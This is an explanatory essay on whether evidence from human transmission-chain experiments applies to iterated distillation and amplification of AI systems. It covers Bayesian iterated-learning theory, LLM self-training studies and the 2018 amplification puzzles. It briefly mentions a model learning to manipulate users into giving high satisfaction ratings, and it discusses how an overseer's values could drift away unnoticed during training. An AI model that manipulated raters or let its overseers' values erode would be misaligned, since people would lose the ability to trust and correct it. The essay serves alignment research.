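# How far evidence from cultural transmission chains applies to iterated distillation of amplified AI systems

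## Two processes in which learners copy earlier learners

In iterated learning, a person learns a behaviour by observing someone who learned it in the same way. Children learn a language from parents who learned it from their own parents, and songs and social stereotypes spread in a similar way. Psychologists study this process with transmission chains, in which each learner learns from what the previous one produced. In many of these experiments, the material has changed along the chain toward forms that learners already find easy.

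Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems. A person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of an AI model, developers train the model to give the same answers by itself, and the person then takes on harder questions with copies of the improved model. The hope is that the final model will be far more capable than the person and still act on the person's judgement. As in a transmission chain, each learner learns from material that an earlier learner helped to make. If copying shifts a drawing or a language toward the learners' habits, it may also shift the judgement the method is meant to preserve. How much of the human evidence applies depends on how closely the two processes resemble each other.

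### A drawing passed from hand to hand

The English psychologist Frederic Bartlett used transmission chains to study memory, and his 1932 book made them known. In one chain, he showed a person a picture of an owl for a fixed time, took it away, and asked her to draw it from memory. The next person saw only that drawing, for the same length of time, and then drew it from memory. Chazelle and Wang (2016) retell the experiment in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*. They put the chain at 20 drawings, and by the end the participants were drawing a cat.

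This example illustrates most of the vocabulary for such chains. Each participant is a learner, who studies a predecessor's output and produces output for a successor. The channel is the data that pass between them, here a single sheet of paper shown for a limited time, and its width is the amount of usable information in those data. Anything the first participant noticed about the owl but didn't draw never entered the channel. The prior is what a learner is disposed to believe or produce before seeing the data; people who have seen and drawn many more cats than owls will tend to fill a gap in memory with something cat-like. Drift is unintended change that accumulates over rounds of copying, such as the owl's disappearance even though every participant was trying to reproduce the picture in front of her.

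An attractor is a form toward which repeated copying moves from many starting points. To show that cats are an attractor, an experimenter would have to start from more than one owl. Chazelle and Wang describe a later experiment that varied the starting point, using lines instead of animals. The first learner saw 20 points scattered around the falling line Y = 1 − X and had to reconstruct them from memory. After nine steps, the last learner's points lay around the rising line Y = X. A random cloud of points led to the same rising line, so the line must have come from the people. Chazelle and Wang add that the experiment needs a new learner at each step, because one person playing all the parts would remember the original.

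Machines that copy one another can show attractors too. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) linked a program that draws images from text to one that describes images in words, and each worked on the other's output for 100 steps. They ran 700 of these loops, with varied opening prompts and seven settings of randomness. The images settled on a small set of motifs, including stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals and palatial rooms. A clustering method gave a count of 12 motifs, but it found 15 to 20 groups when applied to each setting separately, so the exact number is less reliable than the general pattern. Neither program learned during the loops, so they illustrate repeated reproduction by fixed systems, which is only part of what happens in a chain of learners.

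Griffiths and Kalish, in *Language evolution by iterated learning with Bayesian agents*, put the chain into mathematical form. Learner number n sees data $d_{n-1}$, settles on a hypothesis $h_n$ about what lies behind them, and uses that hypothesis to produce new data $d_n$ for the next learner. In Bartlett's case the data are a sketch and the hypothesis is the learner's idea of what the sketch depicts. Griffiths and Kalish assume that learners follow Bayes' rule:

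$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Here $P(h)$ is the prior, $P(d \mid h)$ measures how well a hypothesis accounts for the data, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses the learner considers. Suppose a smudged sketch fits "owl" and "cat" equally well, and the learner's prior makes a cat twice as likely as an owl. After seeing the sketch, she still considers a cat twice as likely. If she draws a cat, the next learner gets a sketch that looks less like an owl than the one she saw.

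Learner n receives $d_{n-1}$ and nothing older. Griffiths and Kalish proved that if learners in such a chain choose hypotheses in proportion to the probabilities above, a long chain ends up reflecting only the prior. A neural network's counterpart to the prior is its inductive bias, the tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others when several fit the data.

### The problem that amplification addresses

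To train a model, developers need a way to tell good output from bad. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can check who won a game of Go, and a person can say what an image shows. Neither source works for setting economic policy or choosing between two designs for a city's transit system, because no program can compute the right answer and one person cannot take in enough of the relevant material to judge a proposed answer. Developers could build the transit system and see how it performs, but each data point would take ten years.

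In practice people use a substitute that is easy to measure. Christiano and colleagues give the example of users' reported satisfaction, which may track long-term benefit to society reasonably well until a model trains hard on it. After that, the model may do best by manipulating users into giving high ratings. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post that summarises Christiano's proposal, presents the difficulty as a trade-off. A model that closely imitates a human expert stays within the range of known human behaviour, which limits both its danger and its ability. Rewarding a model for results lets it surpass people, but even a small gap between the reward and what people want could be disastrous.

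The difficulty remains. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it as a key challenge in almost any plan for aligning AI with human intentions, and gives the example of a human overseer trying to judge the quality of a move by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol. In this literature, the overseer is the human whose judgement the training process should preserve, or whatever stands in for that human.

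### One round of iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues call the human overseer H and the model X. Their transit example serves to follow one round from start to finish.

1. H receives a question Q that is too hard to answer well alone: which of these two transit designs is better?
2. H picks a smaller question that would help, Q₁, such as which design costs less in total. A copy of X answers it, and H reads the answer, A₁.
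3. H asks further subquestions in the same way, up to a fixed number k. One might compare how useful the designs are to different groups of riders, another might look for risks.
4. H weighs the subanswers against one another and writes a final answer, A.
5. Developers train X to predict A when given Q alone.

Steps 1 to 4 are amplification, in which an overseer uses several copies of a model, and more computation, to answer better than the model does by itself. Step 5 is distillation, in which a fast model is trained to reproduce the outputs of a slower or larger system. $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ is the combined system that carries out the first four steps, where $H$ is the overseer who splits the questions and combines the answers, and $X$ is the model whose copies answer the parts. Iterated amplification trains $X$ on the outputs of $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$, then repeats the process with the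 improved $X$.

At first X answers at random, so H ignores it and answers easy questions unaided, and X learns to copy those answers. Once X can handle easy questions, H can break slightly harder ones into easy pieces and use X's help to answer them. X then learns from these better answers, so the training target improves as X does. The teamwork can be inefficient, as long as a team of, say, ten copies of X with a coordinator does slightly better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues hope that the final model will approximate what an exponentially large team of copies of H would do.

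A similar loop had already worked in Go. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, used its neural network repeatedly to search through possible continuations, then trained the network to predict the outcome of the search. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), this took 36 hours to surpass a version that had trained for months. Unlike the transit question, however, Go has a rule that determines who won. In iterated amplification, the only standard for a good answer is how H chooses subquestions and weighs the replies. Those choices include value judgements, such as which risks are acceptable and how to balance one group's convenience against another's costs. The training data in step 5 contain only questions and final answers, not H's intermediate work, so X can learn H's values only from their traces in the answers.

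H cannot answer as many questions as training requires, so the 2018 design adds a second model, H′, which learns from recorded sessions to predict H's subquestions and final answers. $\mathrm{Amplify}^{H'}(X)$ then generates the data on which X trains. The subanswers change as X improves, so H continues to take part to give H′ fresh examples of how H reacts to them. These steps all run in parallel, and the "rounds" are a simplification of a continuous process. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), which calls the same operation Amp(M), also notes that an actual human need not take part every time.

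Commenters on *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* disagreed about whether H disappears after the start. The post describes the first assisted system as taking over H's role as overseer, which suggests that H does. One commenter replied that H is the same human in every round and only the assistant changes, as the post's outline of the algorithm also implies. H has a smaller role in other versions. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* sketches one for large language models in which the amplification comes from longer hidden reasoning, and the next model learns to reach the final answers without that reasoning.

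### The two processes side by side

| | Human transmission chain | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns | A person | The model X |
| From what | The previous person's output | Answers that H, or the stand-in H′, put together with help from copies of X |
| How much data | One drawing, or a few dozen short items | Thousands of recorded decisions by H, and a far larger supply of machine-generated answers |
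| What corrects errors | Usually nothing; in some experiments a score for closeness to the predecessor's output | A training loss that penalises X for departing from the target answer; H can also discard a bad subanswer |
| Is the source seen again? | No | Yes, in so far as H keeps taking part; H′ does much of the work |
| Is anything improved before copying? | Nobody adds a step for it | Yes, this is the purpose of amplification |
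| Does the learner start afresh? | Yes, each learner is a new person | Not in the 2018 design, where training of the same X continues; other versions could train a new model each round |

The human column covers a range of experiments. *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World* describes a well-known design by the linguist Simon Kirby and his colleagues. The first learner studied an artificial language of 27 random strings, one for each combination of three shapes, three colours and three movements. The learner then typed strings for some of those meanings, and these became the next learner's language. *Hierarchical structures emerge from the cultural transmission* reports ten chains of ten people who passed on 60 sequences at each step. These are small amounts of data by the standards of machine learning. In the 2018 experiments on iterated amplification,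 which used simple algorithmic tasks and a hand-coded program in place of a human H, that program alone received between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per task.

Some human chains include feedback. *Cultural evolution creates the statistical structure of language* reanalyses an experiment in which participants watched a sequence of coloured lights, repeated it by pressing buttons, and received a score for how close they came. The target was the sequence the previous participant had produced, so the score could keep a learner near the latest copy but did not measure how far that copy had already moved from the first. The training loss in iterated amplification also measures distance from the latest target, so the contrast in that row of the table is smaller than it looks.

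Researchers have applied the theory of iterated learning to self-training, in which a model is trained on its own outputs or those of an earlier version, with no amplification in between. Ren, Guo and colleagues applied it to several language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) followed two models through ten generations, with 50,000 generated passages at each step. Three literature searches found no experiment that tests the theory on iterated amplification itself, but the searches were not exhaustive and could have missed a relevant experiment under another name.

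Any conclusion about iterated amplification therefore has to be an inference from neighbouring cases, and four of the differences in the table bear on how far the inference reaches:

- With a far wider channel, does drift stop, or does it only take more rounds to appear?
- Can an explicit training loss hold each copy to its target even where the model's prior leans the other way?
- Does going back to H in every round restore what earlier copies lost, given that H sees much of each problem through X's subanswers and that H′ often answers in H's place?
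- When several copies of X work on a problem before the next round of training, do they catch one another's errors or repeat them?

If some drift survives all four, its importance would depend on what it removed. If, after many rounds, X replaces H's reasoning about construction costs with a short rule that leads to the same choice of transit design in every case H cares about, the compression is harmless. Suppose instead that X stops giving weight to a small group of riders who depend on a single route, and that this changes its recommendation in only a few cities, in ways H would have objected to. That is a loss of values, however rare the cases are, and a test that only counts how often X agrees with H could easily miss it.

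## The case that the human evidence applies

Evidence from human chains may apply to AI because the central theorem about chains doesn't depend on anything peculiar to people, such as boredom or a short memory. Griffiths and Kalish leave open the kind of learner, the subject of the hypotheses and the form of the data. Their analysis allows for neural networks, whose weights then represent the hypothesis. They also expect legends, religious concepts and social norms to change in the same way as languages. If they are right, a chain of machines with a shared bias would also have changed Bartlett's owl into something else, though not necessarily into the cat that people produced.

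### Why the starting point stops mattering

Griffiths and Kalish's theorem applies to learners who sample, meaning that they pick a hypothesis at random in proportion to its posterior probability, which is its probability given the data they have seen. People often choose in roughly this way in experiments, a pattern called probability matching. As the chain grows, the probability that its latest learner holds a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever data the first learner saw.

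The proof treats the process as a Markov chain, a sequence in which each state depends on the previous state and on nothing earlier. The state is the hypothesis that the current learner holds. A learner who holds hypothesis $j$ might produce many different sets of data, and each of them gives the next learner some chance of picking hypothesis $i$. Adding up over all possible data gives a fixed probability of moving from $j$ to $i$:

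$$q(i \mid j) = \sum_{d} P(i \mid d)\,P(d \mid j)$$

Now imagine thousands of chains running side by side, and suppose that the share of learners who hold each hypothesis happens to equal the prior. Each possible set of data then turns up exactly as often as the learners expect. Some learners see data that favour hypothesis $i$, others see data that count against it, and over all the chains the two effects cancel:

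$$\sum_{j} q(i \mid j)\,P(j) = \sum_{d} P(i \mid d)\,P(d) = P(i)\sum_{d} P(d \mid i) = P(i)$$

The middle step is Bayes' rule, and the last step holds because the probabilities of all possible data under one hypothesis add up to 1. Once the shares match the prior, they continue to match it.

Chains that start elsewhere also converge to the prior, as long as learners can eventually get from any hypothesis to any other and the chain does not cycle through them in a fixed rhythm. The distance to the prior then shrinks geometrically. Griffiths and Kalish explain this intuitively by noting that the first learner's data are a single piece of information, while the prior influences the chain at every step.

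In an example with two languages, a chain keeps its original language permanently only if speakers never make an error and the two languages never call for the same response. With any noise or overlap, the chain can switch from one to the other. This exception does little to help preserve an overseer's judgement, because two versions of a judgement that disagree only in rare cases give the same answer nearly all the time, so they overlap almost completely.

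A learner's prior covers everything that affects how readily the learner adopts a hypothesis, including experience in other areas and limits on memory, so it need not be innate. Griffiths and Kalish prefer to think of it as the amount of evidence the learner would need before adopting the hypothesis. A language model's prior would include whatever the model learned in earlier training.

### Two rules for judging a transit design

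A simple version of their two-language example shows how quickly the original can disappear. Suppose the original rule gives weight to riders who depend on a single bus route, and a rival rule ignores them. Every learner assigns a prior probability of 0.2 to the original and 0.8 to the rival. Each learner sees one recommendation about a design on which the rules disagree, and the recommendation matches its maker's rule 90% of the time. This is a pure transmission chain because there is no amplification and no overseer intervenes.

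A recommendation in the riders' favour raises the probability of the original rule to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = 0.692$$

and a recommendation against them lowers it to 0.027. A learner whose predecessor held the original sees a favourable recommendation 90% of the time, and so adopts the original with probability 0.9 × 0.692 + 0.1 × 0.027 = 0.626. She mislearns it with probability 0.374. If her predecessor held the rival, she mislearns that with probability 0.1 × 0.692 + 0.9 × 0.027 = 0.094.

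The long-run shares follow from these two error rates. If 200 of 1,000 chains hold the original, about 75 of them lose it in the next generation (200 × 0.374), and about 75 of the other 800 pick it up by mistake (800 × 0.094). The share therefore stays at 0.2, which is the prior. From any other starting point, the gap to 0.2 shrinks each generation to about 0.53 (1 − 0.374 − 0.094) of its previous size.

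| Copies made | Share holding the original, if every chain starts with it | Share holding the original, if every chain starts with the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The data are 90% reliable, and most learners still get the rule right after one copy. After two copies, only a minority of chains hold the original rule. After ten, a fifth still hold it, but just as many would if every chain had begun with the rival rule, so their agreement with the starting point is a coincidence. The share of recommendations favouring the riders falls from 90% to 26%. Giving each learner more recommendations would slow this decline but not change where it ends.

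Griffiths and Kalish also simulated a richer case, with 260 possible languages for naming four meanings. In four of the languages, the parts of a signal corresponded to the parts of its meaning. The other 256 paired signals with meanings arbitrarily. The four structured languages appeared often in the chains when the learners' prior gave them half its weight, and rarely when it gave them 1%. Structure helped a language spread only if the learners already favoured structure. The same should hold for an overseer's values, which would survive pure copying only as far as the copying models already favoured them.

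### Mixed learners and several teachers

The theorem assumes that every learner has the same prior, but people's priors differ. Suppose half the learners in the transit example have no preference between the rules, and the other half have a strong prejudice against the original, with a prior of 0.01. The average prior for the original is then 0.255, but its long-run share is only 0.146, so the end of the chain doesn't show the average prior. Learners without a preference mostly adopt whatever they see, while the prejudiced ones usually overrule it, so the prejudiced half has more influence on the outcome.

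The theorem fits machines better than people on this point, because networks trained from the same starting weights by the same procedure differ from one another much less than undergraduates do.

The number of teachers matters more. Griffiths and Kalish extended their result to a very large population in which each newcomer learns from one member picked at random, and the share of members holding each rule also converges on the prior. The shares need not converge on the prior if each newcomer has several teachers. Suppose each newcomer in the transit example gets one recommendation from each of five members, and treats all five as coming from one person with a single rule. If everyone in a large population starts with the original rule, about 90% still hold it once the population settles. If the population starts evenly split, about 1% end up holding it. With all five recommendations from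 one teacher, the share would have settled at 20% in both cases.

The newcomers' mistake about the source produces this result. When most of a population shares a rule, several matching recommendations look like overwhelming evidence for it, so the majority sustains itself. But the original rule can still become less common, even when everyone holds it at the start. With two teachers per newcomer, its share falls to about 8%, well below the prior. The claim that the starting point never matters is therefore too strong for culture in general. It holds for a single line of descent, which a series of models resembles when each one learns only from the model before it.

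### What 288 students did with a falling line

People may not follow Bayes' rule, so the theorem needed a laboratory test. Guo and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment as confirming it in people. In that experiment, 288 undergraduates in Louisiana formed 32 chains of nine. On each trial, a student saw a horizontal bar and set a second bar to the height she thought went with it. During 50 training trials, a third bar then showed the correct height, and a student who had missed by more than five units on a scale of 100 had to correct her answer before going on. Fifty test trials followed without feedback, half of them with bars she hadn't trained on. Her test answers became the next student's training data, though neither student knew this.

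The experiment ran 32 chains, eight starting from each of four relations between the bars: a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve and a random pairing. By the end, 28 chains had settled on a rising line, usually within a few generations. These included 20 of the 24 that had started with a different relation. Three chains settled on a falling line, and one had not settled after nine students. Chazelle and Wang describe a version with 20 points, which matches a computer simulation published alongside the experiment, with Bayesian learners in place of students.

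Earlier experiments had already shown that people need the least training to learn a rising line, so there is evidence for the bias besides the chains it is supposed to explain. Eleven chains passed on a falling line at least once, which fits a prior that puts most of its weight on rising lines and a little on falling ones. Thirty-two chains are too few to measure those weights, or to show that the chains had reached their long-run proportions of rising and falling lines. They do show that correcting students' errors during training did not preserve the U-shaped curve, because each student was corrected to match the previous student's answers.

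### Chains of language models

If long chains end at the prior, an experimenter can use them to learn what it is. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, tried this with GPT-4. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each of several tasks. In one, GPT-4 read a man's current age and predicted how long he would live. A program then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and GPT-4 predicted again. In another, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and estimated how often the coin would land heads. The program generated ten new flips from the estimate. Over the steps, the estimates moved closer to always or never, as they had in similar experiments with people.

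They also tested whether a prior recovered this way could predict other answers. In a task about whether proteins switch genes on or off, GPT-4's separate judgements about proteins that switch a gene on correlated at 0.86 with predictions from the recovered prior and at 0.85 with predictions from a flat one. For proteins that switch a gene off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the recovered prior had a slightly larger average error. The gain is modest, and they judged the resemblance to human priors by comparing plots by eye.

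GPT-4's weights stayed fixed throughout these chains, and the program that produced the data followed the statistical rule that the theorem requires. Zhu and Griffiths therefore show that a language model has stable defaults that a chain can bring out, but they don't show that training one model on another's answers would build those defaults into the trained model's weights.

In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the models produced the data themselves. The paper's theory concerns learners that pick the most likely hypothesis instead of sampling one. A chain of such learners settles on a peak of the prior. In one task, each rule classified five objects as turning a light on, not turning it on, or undetermined, which gives 243 possible rules. Each model inferred a rule from examples and wrote new examples for the next model. Over the generations, the probability became concentrated on a single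 rule.

The researchers also deliberately changed the prior. They renamed one object "screen" and added a sentence to the instructions about turning off the screen after the experiment. Although the sentence was irrelevant to the task, the chains drifted toward rules in which the screen was off. Stronger hints sped up the drift, and examples that gave stronger evidence for a different rule slowed it. Because the researchers set the bias themselves and the chains then drifted toward it, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a chain whose bias they could only infer from where it ended.

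They then tested whether checking the rules would help. Without a check, the final rules of one GPT-3.5 version explained on average 4.8 of the eight original examples. When an external program tested proposed rules against the originals in each generation, the average rose to 7.7. But the check did not remove the preference for "screen off", which appeared in 70% of final rules without the check and 80% with it. Rules with the screen off fitted the original examples as well as rules with a different value, so the check could not filter out the bias. The researchers had designed the task so that "screen off" was the answer they wanted, but an unwanted bias could pass the check in the same way. In the transit example, checking recommendations against past cases would not protect the riders on a single route if none of those cases involved them.

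Ren and colleagues also ran a test that did change a model's weights. Llama-2-7B wrote several responses to each prompt, a judge model ranked them for helpfulness, and training favoured the higher-ranked ones. Over repeated rounds, the responses grew longer than those of a model trained without repetition. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers limited their length with little loss of helpfulness, although demanding extreme brevity made them less helpful. Ren and colleagues attribute the growth to a bias that repetition amplified. A judge biased towards long answers would also have made the responses longer, so the test does not isolate the effect of the trained model's own prior.

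### Ten generations of self-training

Guo and colleagues ran the closest test so far of the theory on trained models. They wanted to explain model collapse, the gradual decline of models that train on their own output. They used Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, both from 2023. Each chain started from existing text, and in each of the ten generations the current model continued short prompts to produce the 50,000 passages for the next model. They repeated each condition five times with different random seeds.

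The conditions differed in which passages reached the next generation. One kept every passage, another kept a random 70%, and the third kept the 70% that a larger model, Llama-2-13B, scored highest. The model scored each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether it was consistent, and whether a summary preserved its meaning.

With no filter, rare material disappeared first. The researchers ranked 50 types of sentence construction by frequency, divided them into quarters and measured how much variety remained in each. After ten generations, the rarest quarter kept 32% of its original variety and the most common kept 88%. Rhetorical questions and sentences such as "It was Mary who left" disappeared early, while plain sentences with a subject, verb and object survived. The loss of variety decreased linearly with the logarithm of frequency, with a slope of −8.0, close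 to the −7.2 in comparable human data. The reported fit of 0.94 measures how well the line matches the models' data and does not directly measure agreement with people.

Irregular verb forms also declined. The share of regular forms in a test set of English verbs rose from 0.62 to 0.87, and the models began to write "wringed" and "goed". German and Turkish showed the same trend. The active vocabulary of the Llama chain fell from about 28,400 words to 14,200.

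Part of this loss may come from how the models generated text rather than from what they learned. The sampling settings made likely words likelier and cut off the least likely ones at each step, which removes rare material even if a model has learned its training text perfectly. Relaxing one of these settings made the losses smaller, though still clear.

Ordinary accounts of model collapse also predict that rare material will disappear first. Guo and colleagues therefore rely most on a less obvious prediction, that compositionality should rise and then fall. Compositionality is the degree to which sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. Experiments with artificial languages had suggested that learners first make a language more orderly, because orderly patterns are easier to learn. If nobody needs the language to communicate, it then keeps simplifying until it loses useful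 distinctions.

In the unfiltered Llama chain, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Scores on a separate test, in which the model translated unfamiliar sentences into logical notation, rose and fell in the same way. The variety of meanings in the text hardly changed during the rise, which suggests that growing repetition alone did not cause the increase.

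To rule out the possibility that the models were only tidying up messy text at first, the researchers started another chain from artificial passages with perfectly regular grammar. Its score rose from 0.52 to 0.54 before falling to 0.33. They take the initial rise as evidence against the tidying explanation, but it was only 0.02, while the final scores of the five unfiltered runs covered a range of 0.04. The rise from regular text is therefore not well established, although the fall is well established in both chains.

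The filters made a clear difference by the tenth generation:

| Llama-2-7B | Start | No filter | Random 70% | Best 70% by task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositionality score | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy on the translation test | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Share of regular verb forms | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

Discarding passages at random had no detectable benefit, so the benefit of the task-based filter must come from which passages it kept. The filter worked almost as well when the scorer came from another model family and when Mistral was the model in training (0.47 in both cases). Guo and colleagues interpret the filter as a stand-in for the need to communicate. A simpler possible explanation is that any competent judge outside the chain would have helped, because it would have brought in a standard that the chain couldn't alter.

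On either reading, the filter preserved what its tasks measured, much as the external check did in the experiment with the light, but the rest of the text's original features kept drifting, though more slowly. Regular verb forms still became more common, and about a fifth of the vocabulary disappeared. The compositionality score ended above both its starting value and the average of 0.43 for human writing.

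Compositionality changed faster when the channel was narrower. With 5,000 passages per generation instead of 50,000, it peaked in the first or second generation instead of the third. The paper estimates that the narrow chain would settle by about generation 15 and the wide one between 25 and 30, but another of its calculations puts the wide chain 95% of the way there by generation 17. All these figures extrapolate beyond the ten generations reported. In the main chain, compositionality was still falling by about 0.02 per generation at the end, so the similar final scores from natural and regular text do not yet prove that both would settle at the same level.

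Guo and colleagues call their use of the theory a "structural correspondence, not a formal mathematical equivalence". The theorem requires learners to sample from a posterior, and nobody has established when ordinary neural-network training behaves that way. In support of the correspondence, they cite work in which learners that don't follow Bayes' rule drift in similar ways. They also say the results need checking in larger models.

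Their experiment also fits the theorem's assumptions more closely than many real training schemes do. In each generation, they discarded the trained weights and trained the original base model on the new text. Every learner therefore began with the same prior, and change could pass down the chain only through the data. In the 2018 design for iterated amplification, X keeps its weights from one round to the next, so it starts round five with any drift from rounds one to four. That might slow further change, because X already gives most of the answers it is training to reproduce. It might also build earlier errors into the prior. Neither the theorem nor this experiment can establish which effect would be larger.

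## The case that iterated amplification is a different process

Griffiths and Kalish's theorem assumes that each learner's data come only from the previous learner. Iterated amplification departs from this by design, because X trains on the answers of a team directed by H or the stand-in H′. Christiano and colleagues expect this team to stay "modestly smarter than X working on its own", so that X "chases this moving target". If they are right, most differences between successive versions of X should be improvements, whereas most changes along Bartlett's chain were losses.

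### What changes when the overseer helps to write the data

In the theorem's proof, the effects of different data cancel once the share of learners holding each hypothesis matches the prior. This happens because each possible set of data $d$ then appears with the probability $P(d)$ that the learners assign to it. Suppose instead that H and several copies of a model holding hypothesis $j$ produce the data together, and let $A_H(d \mid j)$ be the probability that they produce $d$. The sum of $A_H(d \mid j)\,P(j)$ over all hypotheses doesn't have to equal $P(d)$, because H makes some data more common than the learners expect. The effects then no longer cancel, and the chain can settle somewhere other than the prior.

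The transit example shows how much the result can change. In the pure chain, the original rule, which gives weight to riders who depend on a single bus route, settled at its prior probability of 20%. In a second version, H, who holds the original rule, reads each recommendation before the next learner sees it and reverses some of those that go against these riders. Everything else stays the same, and the learners don't know that H has intervened.

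| Recommendations against the riders that H reverses | Long-run share of the original rule, one recommendation per learner | Long-run share, five recommendations per learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 1 in 20 | 25% | 42% |
| 1 in 2 | 54% | 98% |
| All | 69% | over 99% |

In the pure chain, extra recommendations only slow the decline. Once H intervenes, they also reflect H's judgement, so they change where the chain ends. The original rule reaches the same share even if every learner starts with the rival rule. But if H notices none of the bad recommendations, the riders are no better off than in the pure chain.

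A chain of perfect copiers preserves whatever it starts with, including mistakes. Iterated amplification, by contrast, changes a mistaken X even if X copies its target perfectly, because the way H combines answers produces a target that differs from X. X stops changing only when it already gives the same answers as the assisted overseer, that is, when $X = \mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$. If every question eventually breaks down into pieces that H can answer alone, H's judgement determines the answers to those pieces, then the answers built on them, and so on up to the hardest question.

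*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes the end point of iterated amplification as a huge tree of humans who consult one another. It contrasts the influence of those humans with "memetic selection", in which ideas spread because they are good at spreading. Transmission chains raise a similar worry. But training reaches this end point only with unlimited data, model capacity and training time. Real training stops short of it, and the model's prior can affect the remaining difference.

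### Five puzzles with a program in place of the human

Christiano and colleagues first tested the scheme on five kinds of puzzle. In each, X received a large set of facts, such as the links in a network, and answered questions about them. A hand-coded program replaced H.

| Task | Question for X | How H splits it | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an element land after up to 63 repetitions of the same shuffle? | Find where it lands after half the shuffles, then repeat from there | 7,000 |
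| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables? | Evaluate the two variables it depends on, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains a given point? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network of one-way links? | Find the next point on the path, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
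| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all binary strings that fit a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

Suppose the question is where element 5 lands after 40 shuffles. H asks X where it lands after 20, then asks where the element in that position lands after another 20. X learned its 20-shuffle answers from targets built on 10-shuffle answers, and so on down to single shuffles, which H can look up directly and always correctly. Training keeps using both H's method and these lookups. An early X that answers everything wrongly therefore does no lasting harm, because H can answer questions about two or three shuffles without it.

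The shortest-path task shows how the target can be better than X even though H doesn't know the answer. To find the next point on a path, H compares X's suggestion with another candidate, which may be a second suggestion from X or a random neighbour of the starting point. H checks that both points are neighbours of the starting point, asks X how far each one is from the destination, and keeps the closer. When X's replies are inconsistent or inconclusive, H gives a question mark instead of an answer.

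For comparison, the researchers also trained models directly on correct answers, using ordinary supervised learning. Iterated amplification solved all five tasks with "at worst a modest slowdown". It used thousands or tens of thousands of queries to H per task, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers.

These figures count different things, and splitting a question is much easier than answering it. X also needed a very large number of answers, which the machines generated. Generating each answer took three to ten calls to both X and H′, and X trained on each answer about ten times. Generating the answers therefore took about as much computation as learning from them, which doubled the computation per question. H's contribution to X's training came through a much smaller dataset, the queries that H′ learned from.

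Christiano and colleagues also tracked the accuracy of X and its target separately on the shuffling task. X was always less accurate than the assisted system it was imitating. At each new level of difficulty, the assisted system was slightly less accurate than X was one level below, because it needed several correct subanswers from X. Errors therefore accumulate as questions get harder. If X lost 1% of its target's correct answers at each level through imperfect imitation, and every wrong subanswer made the final answer wrong, X would be right 99% of the time on two or three shuffles but only about 73% of the time on 32 to 63. More generations add to the loss in a human chain, but more rounds of training can reduce it here, because X gets better at imitating its target at every level.

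### What the puzzles cannot show

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a program splitting puzzles correctly is no evidence that people can split real problems, or that H′ could learn how they do it. They also chose training questions that covered every subquestion H might ask. A developer starting from real questions would have to arrange that coverage, because X would otherwise have had little practice on some of the subquestions H needs answered. X learned by direct imitation, but Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important uses would instead train X to maximise a reward derived from the assisted overseer.

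The 2018 experiment's most serious limitation as evidence about drift is its choice of tasks. Each puzzle has a correct answer that H's rules lead to, so a shortcut that changes X's answers shows up as an error. In Ren and colleagues' experiment with the light, the bias toward "screen off" persisted because several rules fitted the evidence equally well. The transit question leaves a similar choice open, unlike the puzzles, because its answer depends on value judgements as well as facts. The 2018 experiment involved no value judgements, so it could not show whether they would survive.

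The experiment also had no separate generations. X trained continuously for 100,000 to 200,000 batches of data, and the copies that helped H used an average of X's weights over roughly the last 1,000 batches. This averaging made training more stable in early trials. X's "predecessor" was therefore a blend of its own recent states rather than a finished model training a new one. The experiment shows that the training target can keep changing without the process failing. It doesn't test what would happen if developers started each round with a fresh model, as Guo and colleagues did in their self-training chains.

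### Later loops that train on improved outputs

Developers of language models have since adopted parts of the scheme, and one company, Deep Cogito, has adopted its name. According to Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), the model first uses extra computation to find better answers, for example by reasoning step by step, checking its work or sampling several responses. The company then trains the model to reach those answers directly, and repeats the process. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extends this to a model with 671 billion parameters, whose training also rewards good reasoning steps. By the company's own figures, this model matches a version of the rival model DeepSeek R1 with 60% shorter chains of reasoning.

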